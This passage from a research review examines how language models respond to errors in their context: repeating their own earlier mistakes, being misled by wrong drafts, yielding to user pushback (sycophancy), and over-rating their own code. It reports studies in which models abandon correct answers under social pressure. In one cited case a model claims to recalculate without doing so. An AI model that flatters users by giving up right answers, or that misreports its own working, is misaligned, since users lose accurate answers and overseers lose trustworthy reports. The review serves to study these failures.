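Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons why thinking helped. These models' later training rewards them for correct answers, which may weaken their tendency to continue a text. The test also removed the reasoning behind earlier answers from the conversation, leaving less for the model to imitate. But both conditions also held for Cheng and colleagues' Qwen3 models, whose drafts left out the hidden reasoning, so neither is enough to protect a model from repeating the mistakes it sees.

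The instruction to check the draft doesn't explain the lower accuracy either. When Cheng and colleagues removed it for three models, accuracy stayed well below what the models achieved without a draft. On GPQA, removing the instruction raised GPT-OSS-120B's score from 35.7% to 38.2% but lowered Nemotron-32B's from 49.4% to 39.4%.

The most plausible explanation is that a wrong solution to the problem at hand contains an approach the model can reuse. Much of that approach is sound, and the model has to give it up before it can find a better one. Even correct solutions to similar problems misled the reasoning models that Wang, Liang and colleagues tested, apparently because the models copied steps that did not fit. A wrong total, by contrast, contains no method for the next addition, and Sinha and colleagues observed that the models' reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers.

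Reasoning also helps more with some kinds of task than with others. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that on tasks that reward step-by-step calculation, thinking models recovered from their failures two to three times as often as ordinary chat models. On LogiQA2, a set of logic questions that the study classes as pattern matching, the ordinary models recovered more often. Adding numbers to a total is step-by-step calculation, so by this standard it is a task where reasoning should help.

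Researchers could test the explanation by filling a reasoning model's history with wrong worked solutions to other problems of the same kind. If accuracy stayed stable, the danger would be limited to cases where the model returns to a problem it has already got wrong. If accuracy fell, reasoning models would be subject to self-conditioning too, and adding numbers would be too easy a task to reveal it.

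Prompting a model to reason or check itself does not replace training it to reason. Gemma 3 models still self-conditioned on the running-total task when Sinha and colleagues prompted them to think step by step and filled the history with written-out reasoning. Telling models to verify the last total before continuing helped Gemma 3 in the early turns, but the extra text soon filled its context and accuracy collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, and they sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

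Newer reasoning models also have trouble with their own earlier replies. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a test of long conversations, compares models' scores when they read their own earlier replies, a full supplied history, or only the user's messages. On one type of task, 17 models averaged 61.3% with their own replies, 75.4% with the supplied history and 75.1% with the user's messages alone. Kimi K2.6, with thinking switched on, scored 61.3%, 80.5% and 84.1%, in the same order. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of errors, because a model's own replies may also be longer or vaguer than the supplied ones, but it gives no reason to think that newer models avoid the problem.

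### Errors that the context marks as wrong

Most of this evidence comes from uncorrected errors. Neither Sinha and colleagues nor Nam and colleagues told the models that anything was wrong, so their results don't show what happens when a teacher or user points out the mistake or a test reveals it.

Marking a draft as wrong often makes it much less harmful. Cheng and colleagues stress that marked drafts still did harm, which is true of most of their comparisons. But for Qwen3-32B on GPQA, a wrong draft lowered the score by 23 points when the prompt left it unmarked and by fewer than 3 when the prompt marked it. On the general-knowledge questions, the score was even higher with a marked draft than with no draft, probably in part because the questions were multiple-choice and the model could rule out one option.

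GPT-OSS-120B is a clear exception. It did worse on all four mathematics competitions when the draft was marked as wrong than when it was not. The warning may have led it to reject useful steps along with the final answer, or to focus on finding faults, but the results can't distinguish between these explanations.

Recognizing the error also protects some models better than others. Cheng and colleagues examined cases where a model had correctly judged the draft to be wrong before solving the problem. On the 2024 AIME problems, Nemotron-32B then scored 93.3%, compared with 83.8% without a draft, while GPT-OSS-20B scored 28.5%, compared with 51.9%. These figures probably overstate this protection, because models are more likely to spot errors in problems they understand. Even with that advantage, GPT-OSS-20B did much worse after seeing a draft it had correctly judged to be wrong than it did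 with no draft.

Serval started each later message with the true count, which is closer to a correction than a warning that an answer is wrong. All 20 runs returned to the right number, usually after a single step. But Serval repeated the reminder every time, so it isn't clear whether one correction would have been enough. Copying a number is also much easier than applying a lesson to a new question.

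If a model continues the patterns in its context, a corrected error could affect its next answer in more than one way. Suppose the model says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the user replies that it is Canberra, and the user then asks about Turkey. So far, the model makes mistakes and the user corrects them, so the likeliest continuation might be another mistake, "Istanbul". If the model's own turn had ended with "Canberra", the pattern would favour a right answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense tested corrective in-context learning, in which models see their wrong labels next to the right ones, and found that the models continued the pattern of switching labels. Researchers who show a model its corrected mistakes therefore need to consider whose turn contains the correction.

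### Removing errors from the conversation

If errors in the context cause the damage, the simplest remedy is to remove them. Sinha and colleagues gave Gemma 3 12B only the most recent turns of the running-total task, and its accuracy improved as they shortened this window. But shortening the history also removes the effect of length, so the improvement isn't all due to the missing errors. The task also suits this remedy unusually well, because the model needs only the last total and the list of words.

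Other tasks depend on the model's earlier output. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 35.0% on another type of task in *Hy-MultiTurn* with its own replies in the conversation and 16.6% without them. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports that keeping Qwen3 models' earlier reasoning in the conversation improved their use of software tools over several turns by about 2% to 5%. Deleting everything the model has written would remove its errors but also notes it still needs.

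Cheng and colleagues tried a more selective approach, in which the model first plans its own strategy without seeing the draft and then keeps only the draft's correct and useful steps. On GPQA this brought Qwen3-32B back to 58.4%, about the same as without a draft, and GPT-OSS-120B to 54.9%. It helped Qwen3-32B less on a test of code reasoning, where the model scored 75.8% with no draft, 54.9% with the unfiltered draft and 62.9% after filtering. The method at least doubles the computation needed for an answer, and it relies on the model's ability to judge which steps are correct, which is in doubt.

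Developers can also train models to withstand errors in the context. Nam and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, and inserted wrong answers into the training conversations. Gemma-2-2B improved most. Before training, it scored 10.0% on ToMBench, a test of reasoning about other people's thoughts, when its context contained three wrong answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised this to 29.0%, and training with inserted errors raised it to 69.5%. The benefit extended to tests that the model had not trained on. Qwen3-4B gained less on social reasoning, averaging 65.2% after training with inserted errors and 47.3% after ordinary training. On logical reasoning, ordinary training did just as well.

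This training did not reliably help models correct their own mistakes. When Qwen3-4B made three attempts at GPQA questions, reading its earlier answers each time, it reached 54.0% with or without the training. Gemma-2-2B improved, reaching 34.9% compared with 26.8% after ordinary training. Nam and colleagues explain that resisting a wrong answer preserves an ability the model already has, whereas correcting its own failed attempt may require one it lacks. Models usually make their own errors on questions they find hard, while an inserted error can accompany a question the model would otherwise have answered correctly.

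Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B to start over when it judged a draft to be wrong. When the prompt contained a wrong draft, this training raised the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems from 17.5% to 40.6%, still below the 51.9% it scored without a draft. The gain on the 2025 problems was only two points. The trained model also made poorer use of correct drafts, because it had learned to ignore more of what it read.

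## The case that criticism makes a model give way

Criticism can distort a model's judgement even when it has made no mistake. Suppose a model correctly answers that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and the user replies, "That's wrong." The reply is evidence that the answer is wrong, since people object to wrong answers more often than to right ones, but it may also act as social pressure. Developers usually finish training a model on people's ratings of its replies. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) cites evidence that people give higher ratings to replies that affirm their views. Such training can therefore reward sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong.

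Deference means changing an answer in response to an objection more readily than the objection justifies as evidence. To measure it, researchers first have to work out how strong that evidence is.

### How much an objection should count

Bayes' rule gives the answer if we know how reliable the objector is. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer to a question with two options, and a source that is right 70% of the time picks the other option. Either the model is right and the source is wrong, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.3, or the model is wrong and the source is right, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.7. The model's confidence in its answer should therefore become

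$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.24}{0.38} \approx 0.63.$$

The model should become less confident but keep its answer. On a two-way question, it should switch only if the source's accuracy is higher than its own confidence, assuming the two make mistakes independently. Here, disagreement should lower the model's confidence by 17 points, from 80% to 63%, while agreement from the same source should raise it by only 10 points, to 90%. A stronger reaction to disagreement is therefore not necessarily a bias.

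How much a bare challenge, such as "Are you sure?", reveals about an answer depends on how often the user challenges right and wrong answers. If a user challenges 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, a challenge should lower the model's confidence from 80% to 57%. If a researcher challenges every answer, the model's confidence should stay at 80%. But the model can't distinguish the researcher from the user. Experiments that challenge every answer may therefore count yielding as a failure in some cases where it would be sensible with ordinary users.

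Often nobody knows how accurate the objector is, or even what the right answer is. For such cases, *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) asks the model for every probability in Bayes' rule, such as how likely a piece of evidence would be if a negotiation were going to succeed, and how likely if it were going to fail. It then checks whether the model's final confidence follows from those estimates.

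### Stubborn and easily shaken

Kumaran and colleagues compared models with the Bayesian benchmark, mainly using Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. The model first chose between two possible latitudes for a city. A second prompt gave it advice from the invented adviser, whose stated accuracy varied, and asked for a final answer. The adviser agreed, disagreed or was neutral. In the neutral case, "xx" replaced the adviser's answer. The second prompt also either showed the model its own first answer or replaced it with "xx". The researchers could measure the model's confidence in its first answer from its token probabilities and then hide that answer completely, which is impossible with people because they remember what they said.

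The model was much less likely to change its answer when it could see that answer. Averaged over the three kinds of advice, it changed 32.5% of its answers when they were hidden and 13.1% when they were visible. It changed visible answers only after opposing advice, which led it to switch 39.2% of the time, compared with 85.0% when the answer was hidden.

The next table shows the model's final confidence in its first answer minus the Bayesian benchmark, in percentage points. Positive numbers mean the model was too confident.

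| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | +21 |
| Agrees | +5 | +9 |
| Disagrees | −30 | +9 |

The same model can be both stubborn and easily swayed because of two opposite biases. Seeing its own answer makes it more confident, although the answer adds no new information, and opposing advice makes it lose too much confidence. When the first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved the model's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule, while supporting advice moved it only 1.10 times as far. In the worked example, a fall 2.58 times the correct size would take the model's confidence from 80% to about 37%, and it would wrongly switch answers.

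An adviser that is right half the time on a two-choice question is no better than a coin toss. Yet when the model could not see its own first answer, it switched more often than not after such advice unless its initial confidence was above 77%. With advisers that were 60% and 70% accurate, it needed initial confidence of 92% and 96% to keep its answer more often than not, although 60% and 70% should have been enough.

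When the model could see its answer, as in an ordinary conversation, the two biases partly cancelled out. Opposing advice still had about twice the effect it should have had, after the researchers allowed for the boost from seeing the answer, but overall the model ended up 9 points too confident. It was more often too attached to its answer than too ready to abandon it. GPT-4o also showed both biases.

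In a test that asked which of two numbers was even, Kumaran and colleagues put a wrong answer in the model's turn, and the model changed it 74.5% of the time. It changed its own answers, which were right, only 8.8% of the time, so it was not simply copying the answer it could see. Sycophancy doesn't explain the results well either, because it should make a model overreact to agreement too. The advice also came from another model, not the user, and that model disagreed with right and wrong answers alike, so its advice was not a real correction.

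### Asking a model whether it is sure

Early studies found that asking models to reconsider did more harm than good. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues asked models to review and revise their answers without telling them whether the answers were correct. On CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review. GPT-4's accuracy on school arithmetic fell from 95.5% to 91.5%, and to 89.0% after a second review. In the FlipFlop experiment (Philippe Laban and colleagues, *Are You Sure?*, 2023), a simple challenge from the user also made models change their answers and lowered their accuracy.

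Some earlier papers had reported that self-correction worked. Huang and colleagues showed that these papers used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, so it could never change a right answer to a wrong one. With this help, GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% on the everyday questions. The model was asked to try again only when it was wrong, so each request was a real but incomplete correction.

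Overall accuracy combines two opposite changes, and Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, counts them separately. Small open models answered multiple-choice questions, and after every answer, right or wrong, the user said, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" If $a$ is the share of first answers that are right, $k$ the share of those that the model abandons, and $c$ the share of wrong answers that it corrects, accuracy changes by

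$$\Delta = (1-a)\,c - a\,k.$$

Qwen3-4B first answered 66.0% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. When it could write up to 1,024 tokens before answering again, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones. Its accuracy rose by 5.7 points, because the corrections added 14.7 points and the abandoned answers took away 9.0. With a limit of 96 tokens, it corrected 12.3% and abandoned 8.4%, and accuracy fell by 1.3 points, which could be chance. The main effect of the shorter limit was that the model corrected fewer of its mistakes.

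The formula also implies that a challenge helps only if the model's accuracy before the challenge is below $c/(c+k)$, which is 76% for Qwen3-4B with long replies. A more accurate model has more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to fix, so the same challenge can help on hard questions and hurt on easy ones.

These gains don't show that the challenge itself helped. Lee's models gave their first answer immediately, as a single letter, and could reason only after the user objected. They might have improved just as much if the user had politely asked them to think it through, but the experiment didn't test that. Even with long replies, the challenge also made Qwen3-4B abandon 11.3% of the right answers it had given with at least 90% confidence.

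Other small models did much worse. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) tested a Qwen and a Llama model with several kinds of pushback, including doubt expressed without a reason and emotional appeals. The models abandoned 42% to 43% of their right answers and corrected only 12.5% to 14% of their wrong ones. By Lee's formula, pushback with these effects lowers the accuracy of any model that initially gets more than about a quarter of its answers right.

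### Challenges and real corrections

A model can reconsider a calculation, but it can't easily work out a fact it doesn't know. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, tested small and medium-sized open models on short factual questions, objecting to their answers with and without supplying another answer. Telling the models they were wrong without supplying an answer made them abandon right answers but hardly ever corrected wrong ones. Qwen2.5-7B gave 81 wrong answers that it kept when the question was repeated once. Asking again over several turns corrected two of them, and asking in a new chat corrected none. Supplying the right answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the wording.

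However, the models weren't judging the corrections carefully. A plausible wrong answer from the user also made them abandon many right ones. Text from a search engine had a similar effect. Retrieved sentences that contained the right answer fixed about 70% of the persistent errors, but sentences without it made the models abandon as many as 70% of their right answers.

Qwen2.5-7B also stated lower confidence as the user sent more follow-up messages, even when the user supplied the right answer and accuracy rose. Its expected calibration error fell after a single follow-up, but an overconfident model can reduce that error just by lowering its confidence on every answer.

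Several studies compare how easily models lose right answers and repair wrong ones, but they don't all use equivalent messages. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) showed models the answers of six invented peers, who gave no reasons. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) had a user suggest a wrong answer when the model was right. When the model was wrong, they supplied a reference note supporting the right answer. The table includes one of Lee's models for comparison.

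| Study and model | Message after a right answer | Right answers lost | Message after a wrong answer | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee, Qwen3-8B, long replies | Bare challenge | 12.6% | Bare challenge | 43.1% |
| *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Qwen | Pushback | 41.8% | Pushback | 12.5% |
| Qu and colleagues, four models | Six peers agree on a wrong answer | 62.9% | Six peers agree on the right answer | 51.5% |
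| Ma and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | User suggests a wrong answer | 70.5% | Reference note | 60.7% |
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | User suggests a wrong answer | 17.1% | Reference note | 53.7% |

Only the last three rows include real corrections. The questions a model first got wrong are probably harder than the ones it got right, so a repair rate below the loss rate doesn't necessarily mean that the model resists correction.

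Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct. Models lost right answers 47 points more often when their peers were unanimously wrong than when their peers disagreed, but corrected wrong answers only 19 points more often when their peers were unanimously right. However, three of the six peers in the divided group gave the right answer, and the other three each gave a different wrong one. The comparison group therefore already favoured the right answer, which left less room for right peers to help. Qwen2.5-7B was about as easy to correct as to mislead. It followed a unanimous group almost every time, losing 95.5% of its right answers when the group was wrong and correcting 98.2% of its wrong ones when the group was right.

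### Recalculating or giving way

Recent commercial models differ in how they respond to an objection, and some check their work. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven of them by replaying a conversation with and without one line of pushback. Both versions asked for a second answer, so the comparison removes the effect of being asked again.

Six of the models did an arithmetic task that involved tracking two changing counters through many rounds and judging whether one of the counters passed a threshold. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed a new calculation in 15% of its second answers when it received no pushback, and in 70% to 91% after most of the polite objections. Between 85% and 94% of those recalculated answers were right. A mild challenge made the model abandon wrong answers more often than right ones, by 65 percentage points. In this task, the challenge gave no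 information about the answer but prompted the model to work it out again.

Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly gave way. When the user stated the opposite opinion and the model showed no working, it switched 98% of the time. Overall, the user's opinion made it abandon right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points. In one reply it said it was recalculating, showed no calculation and gave a new wrong value. Counting only changed answers would hide the difference between the two models' behaviour.

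How readily a model gives way to one kind of objection also doesn't predict how readily it gives way to another. Huang and Zhang compared ten models on moral questions, where they did not score answers as right or wrong. An opposing opinion made GPT-5 mini change its judgement 38 points more often than no pushback did, while a mild challenge that stated no opinion added only 5 points. For Haiku 4.5 the figures were 13 and 22. Across the ten models, the ranking by sensitivity to opinions was almost unrelated to the ranking by sensitivity to challenges. Most of the models ran without extended reasoning, so the results may understate how well they could check themselves.

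A model that monitors itself well should give up its doubtful answers first. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) told models their answers were incorrect and measured whether the models defended confident answers more often than hesitant ones. A score of 1 means the chance of defending an answer always rose with confidence, and −1 means it always fell. Over four sets of questions, GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44, but Gemini scored −0.17 on difficult science questions. All the models defended right answers more often than wrong ones, so they were at least partly selective about which answers they gave up.

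### Pressure from the user or trust in the text

Models might defer to users because they seek approval, or because they give too much weight to any claim in their context. Shapira and colleagues tested these explanations on two Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and two versions of GPT-5.6. For questions the models could answer, the researchers attributed the same plausible wrong answer to different sources. Models followed a user more often than they followed an unknown third party, which fits social pressure, but they followed an apparently credible source much more often than either. When the user and a reliable source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

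The researchers also told the models either that the user would see the reply or that only an independent grader would. This made little difference, although a model that agreed only to please the user should have stopped agreeing when told the user wouldn't see its answer.

Ma and colleagues also found that Llama-3.1-8B corrected 60.7% of its errors after reading a reference note, but only 53.9% when the same note appeared as something the user thought. The other three models gave the note less weight too when it came from the user. User pressure still seems to have some separate effect, since Atwell and colleagues found that models shifted their estimates towards the user's opinion even after accounting for how the models treated other evidence. But much of what looks like giving in to criticism appears to be too much trust in whatever the context contains.

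### Training models to change their minds selectively

The main reply to this case is that users who object are often right, and a model that never gives way can't be corrected. A low rate of deference can therefore be a bad sign. In another test by Shapira and colleagues, half of the suggested answers were right. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Sonnet 5 78%. When the suggestion came from a credible source, Opus 5's rate rose to only 27%, while Sonnet 5's rose to 98%. Instructions that made models less sycophantic also tended to make them ignore reliable sources.

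Training a model to resist pressure can also make it less responsive to good evidence. Ma and colleagues trained four small models to keep right answers under pressure. On one set of questions, this made Llama-3.1-8B give way 33 points less often, but its use of good evidence fell by about 50 points. Training models both to resist pressure and to use good evidence worked better. On questions about lesser-known people and things, the same model gave way 47 points less often and corrected 13.5 points more of its errors when given evidence. But this joint training failed to improve both abilities in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and question set.

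Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, had more success training a model to correct its own mathematics. In their method, SCoRe, they tell the model only that its first attempt might contain an error, then ask for a second. Before training, Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second, because the model changed right answers to wrong ones on 15.8% of the problems and corrected wrong ones on 4.6%.

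Training on examples of good revisions was not enough to teach the model to correct its own mistakes. After training only on successful corrections, it changed a right answer to a wrong one on 19.6% of problems, more often than before. When the examples also included right answers left unchanged, its revisions no longer turned right answers wrong or wrong answers right. Models also learned to fix the errors in the training examples but not the new errors they made themselves.

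SCoRe instead rewards the model for correct answers as it revises its own attempts. The first stage trains the second attempt while keeping the first close to the original model's output, so that the model doesn't learn to give its best answer first and then leave it unchanged. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus when the second improves on the first. After training, the model changed a right answer to a wrong one on only 1.4% of problems. The share of its wrong answers that it fixed rose from about 10% to 14.5%, and its second attempts were now 4.4 points more accurate than its first.

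If SCoRe had only made Gemini less likely to revise, Gemini would have fixed fewer errors, so SCoRe seems to have made it better at deciding when to revise. Most of the improvement still came from leaving right answers alone. The method also needs problems with answers a computer can check. Because the prompt states only that there might be an error, these results don't show whether the model could keep a right answer when a user insists it is wrong.

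## Whether it matters that the mistake is the model's own

Many of the errors in these experiments were not the model's own. Sinha and colleagues wrote wrong totals into the model's turns, and Cheng and colleagues often used drafts from other models. If a model treats its own mistakes differently from other mistakes, these experiments may not show what happens when someone confronts it with one it made.

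An error can count as the model's own because the model wrote it, because it appears in the model's turn, or because the prompt attributes it to the model. A model may be more likely to accept its own error than someone else's simply because it would give that answer anyway.

### The same error in two places

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same errors either in the model's turn or in the user's message. In one example, the user asks what 1 + 1 is, and the model's turn already begins "The answer is 3." The model can continue from there, but it often stops. When the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, the model replies that the answer is 2.

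Tsui tested 14 open models without extended reasoning on three sets of problems. The first has 286 trivial questions like this one. The second has 1,313 solutions to school arithmetic problems, each with an error added by GPT-4.1. The third has 448 harder mathematics problems with real errors made by a language model that was not among those tested.

The "self-correction blind spot" is the share of successful corrections that a model loses when the error moves from the user's message to its own turn:

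$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{error in the model's turn})}{P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}.$$

The blind spot is 0 if the model recovers equally often from errors in its own turn and in the user's message, and 1 if it never recovers from errors in its own turn. (Tsui also sets it to 0 if the model never recovers from errors in the user's message.) The average over the 14 models was 64.5%, which is not the share of errors they missed. For example, a model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message and 28.4% of those in its own turn has a blind spot of 64.5%.

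The table shows how often the models reached the right answer, on average.

| Problems | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's turn | Error in the model's turn, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School arithmetic | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" reduced it less. The models could therefore correct most of these errors, but usually didn't do so without a cue.

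However, moving the error also changes what the model has to do next. The model must reply to a user's message, but it can stop after an error in its own turn, and "Wait" makes stopping there unnatural. Tsui therefore limits the conclusion to the error's role in the conversation and doesn't claim that authorship matters. All the answers in the benchmark are wrong, so the results don't show whether "Wait" would also make models abandon right answers.

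Other labels can have the same effect as moving the error to the user's message. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, kept a wrong claim identical and changed only the label for its source. Models explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it was labelled as coming from an outside source than when it was labelled as their own thought. The increase was statistically significant in 10 of 12 combinations of model and subject. Labelling the claim as stored memory worked best in most of the mathematics tests, and labelling it as a user message worked best in logic.

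Tsui traces the blind spot to chat models' training examples, which are mostly polished answers. In five common sets of these examples, the typical answer contained no words like "Wait" or "However". Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples rich in corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. On school arithmetic, the model's recovery from errors in its own turn rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, while its recovery from errors in the user's message fell from 65.2% to 55.6%. Both changes made the blind spot smaller.

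Reasoning models, which learn from many examples of backtracking, had a small or negative blind spot, so the 64.5% average shouldn't be applied to current models that reason before they answer.

### Rating work the model has just written

Tsui's models continued from errors they hadn't written. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) varied both who wrote a piece of work and where it appeared. Models wrote code to fix real software problems and rated how likely it was to be correct. The code counted as correct if it passed the software's own tests.

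When a model rated its own code in a new conversation, with the code in the user's message, its ratings had an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC was 0.92 when the model rated code from its previous turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in the same response. Ratings rose more for faulty code than for working code, so the model became worse at telling the two apart as well as more generous.

AUROC fell only when the model had written the code itself and the code appeared in its own turn. When another model had written the code, AUROC was 0.99 in both positions where the score had fallen for the model's own code. The model also rated its own code just as well in a new conversation.

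Khullar and colleagues found that merely telling a model it had written the code made little difference to its ratings of security risk. The ratings were typically within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale, whatever the model was told about who wrote the code. This result may not carry over exactly to ratings of correctness.

These findings seem to conflict with Tsui's, where models had trouble correcting someone else's errors once those errors appeared in the model's own turn. But Tsui's models had to correct the errors without being asked, while Khullar and colleagues explicitly asked for a rating. A request to evaluate the work may be enough to overcome the effect of position, but not the combined effect of position and authorship.

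Khullar and colleagues are inconsistent about which model produced the ratings behind the AUROC figures. They name Claude Sonnet 4 as the rater in one place, but elsewhere describe GPT-5 rating its own code and Claude Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's. If the second description is right, the comparison between a model's own code and another model's code is also a comparison between two raters. An AUROC of 0.99 is also very high for judging code without running it, so the faulty code may have been unusually easy to recognise.

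### Are a model's own errors just more plausible?

A model usually gives the answer it finds most likely, so it has already preferred its own wrong answer to the alternatives. It may find someone else's wrong answer much less likely. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using 1,929 trivia questions, with Gemma 3 27B judging its own answers and three kinds of wrong answer written by GPT-4o.

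| Answer that Gemma judged | Wrong answers it approved | Sensitivity ($d'$) |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 59% | 1.78 |
| A plausible alternative | 31% | 2.57 |
| A related but clearly wrong answer | 11% | 3.07 |
| An unrelated answer | 2% | 5.08 |

Sensitivity rose as the answers became less plausible, so Gemma's own errors may just be the most plausible of the four. The approval rates are better evidence than $d'$ here, because calculating $d'$ requires right answers as well as wrong ones, and at most 8% of GPT-4o's answers were right. The prompt also used the label "the candidate's answer", whereas the main experiment used "your answer", which may have had some effect.

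A larger problem with the comparison is that Gemma's own errors covered only the questions it had got wrong, while GPT-4o's wrong answers covered every question, including the many that Gemma had answered correctly. A model that knows the capital of Australia is Canberra can easily reject "Sydney" from someone else. Gemma's replacements for GPT-4o's answers were right 83% to 89% of the time, while its replacements for its own errors in the main experiment were right only about a third of the time. A fairer test would use only the questions that Gemma had first got wrong.

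*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that models accept their own errors more readily than other models' errors, even when neither position nor labels could explain the difference. Six models that can read images answered questions about medical scans. Each then judged wrong answers from all six in a new conversation, without being told who had written them. The analysis adjusted for some models being more lenient and some models' errors being more convincing, but the odds that a model would accept a wrong answer were still between 2.32 and 8.53 times higher if the answer was its own. A model that accepts half of the other models' errors would therefore accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

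The models probably misread the scan the same way twice. When they answered the question again without seeing their earlier error, they gave the same wrong answer, or one compatible with it, 79.0% of the time. But a model can know the answer to a question that another model got wrong, so this may again explain part of the difference.

Results from other checking tasks also suggest that how plausible a mistake looks matters more than whether the model made it. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked solutions to difficult mathematics problems step by step. Both were worst at finding errors in Gemini's solutions, so GPT-5 was worse at catching another strong model's errors than its own. Errors by the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 were easier to find. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that checkers accepted more wrong solutions from models whose solutions resembled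 their own, even when those models came from a different family.

However, plausibility can't explain everything. Khullar and colleagues found that a model's ratings of its own code changed depending on where the code appeared in the conversation, although the code was equally plausible everywhere. Placing the work in the model's own turn therefore seems to have an additional effect. The earlier finding that Gemma 3 12B became more confident when it could see its first answer also suggests this.

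### Signs of an error inside the model

A model may also fail to use information it has about its errors. In their main experiment, Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma answer 7,227 trivia questions and state its confidence. They then showed it each of its answers and asked whether the answer was correct. Gemma got 75.5% of the questions right. It judged 98% of its right answers to be correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones.

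The researchers recorded the model's internal activity at the line break immediately after the answer. A language model processes text in order, so the later request to check the answer couldn't have affected this activity. They trained linear probes on the activity and compared the probes' predictions with the best predictions from outward signals, such as stated confidence and token probability. The table gives the AUROC of each.

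| What the researchers predicted | Outward signals | Internal activity |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Gemma would approve its answer | 0.908 | 0.986 |
| The same, for wrong answers only | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| Whether a changed answer would be right, after an error | 0.475 | 0.614 |

The first two rows concern what Gemma's verdict was, not whether it was correct. They show that the verdict was largely fixed before anyone asked for it. The last row is closer to self-knowledge because it concerns which errors Gemma could fix. Stated confidence barely predicted this (AUROC 0.524). Internal activity predicted it better, but still only modestly (0.614).

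Gemma's internal activity also contained signs of doubt that did not appear in its verdicts. When asked again for the correct answer, Gemma changed 27% of the wrong answers it had just approved. Its internal activity predicted which ones it would change with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.556 for outward signals.

To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers replaced the representation of each answer with an uninformative average. Gemma's $d'$ fell from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring normal activity at the line break in a single layer brought it back to 0.89. Disrupting only the line break had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer carried the same information.

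This result helps to explain how a word as uninformative as "Wait" can lead to a correction. Tsui found a pattern of internal activity that differs depending on whether the error is in the model's turn or the user's message. Shifting Llama-3.1-8B's activity towards the pattern for user messages raised its recovery rate on school arithmetic from 1.9% to 25.8%. "Wait" hardly changed this pattern, so it must do something other than make the model treat its own text as the user's.

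### Real errors and inserted ones

Tests with inserted errors may measure something quite different from how models handle their real mistakes. Tsui also collected mathematical and factual errors that three small models had made themselves, and put them in the user's message. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, compared with an average of 88.1% for inserted errors in school arithmetic. The results aren't directly comparable because the problems and models differ, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

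Correcting a real error may require an ability the model lacks, as Nam and colleagues pointed out. Tsui inserted errors to avoid this problem, so the 64.5% figure measures unused correction ability under controlled conditions. It doesn't estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in ordinary use.

Inserted errors can also be unusually easy to spot. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had seven models begin solving mathematics problems. Another model then altered the unfinished solutions, for example by changing 1.5 to 15, and the original models continued from there. Silver and colleagues warn that such changes may make recovery artificially easy, because the original models would have been unlikely to write them.

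Silver and colleagues also inserted errors into solutions that a different model had begun, but still presented the text as part of the tested model's turn. On school arithmetic, QwQ, an early reasoning model, reached the right answer 66.4% of the time when it had begun the solution itself and 24.0% when another model had. For the other six models, the difference was less than five percentage points. They suggest that QwQ's self-checking depends on continuing text in its own style. QwQ's result contrasts with Khullar and colleagues' finding that familiar text made models worse at rating their code.

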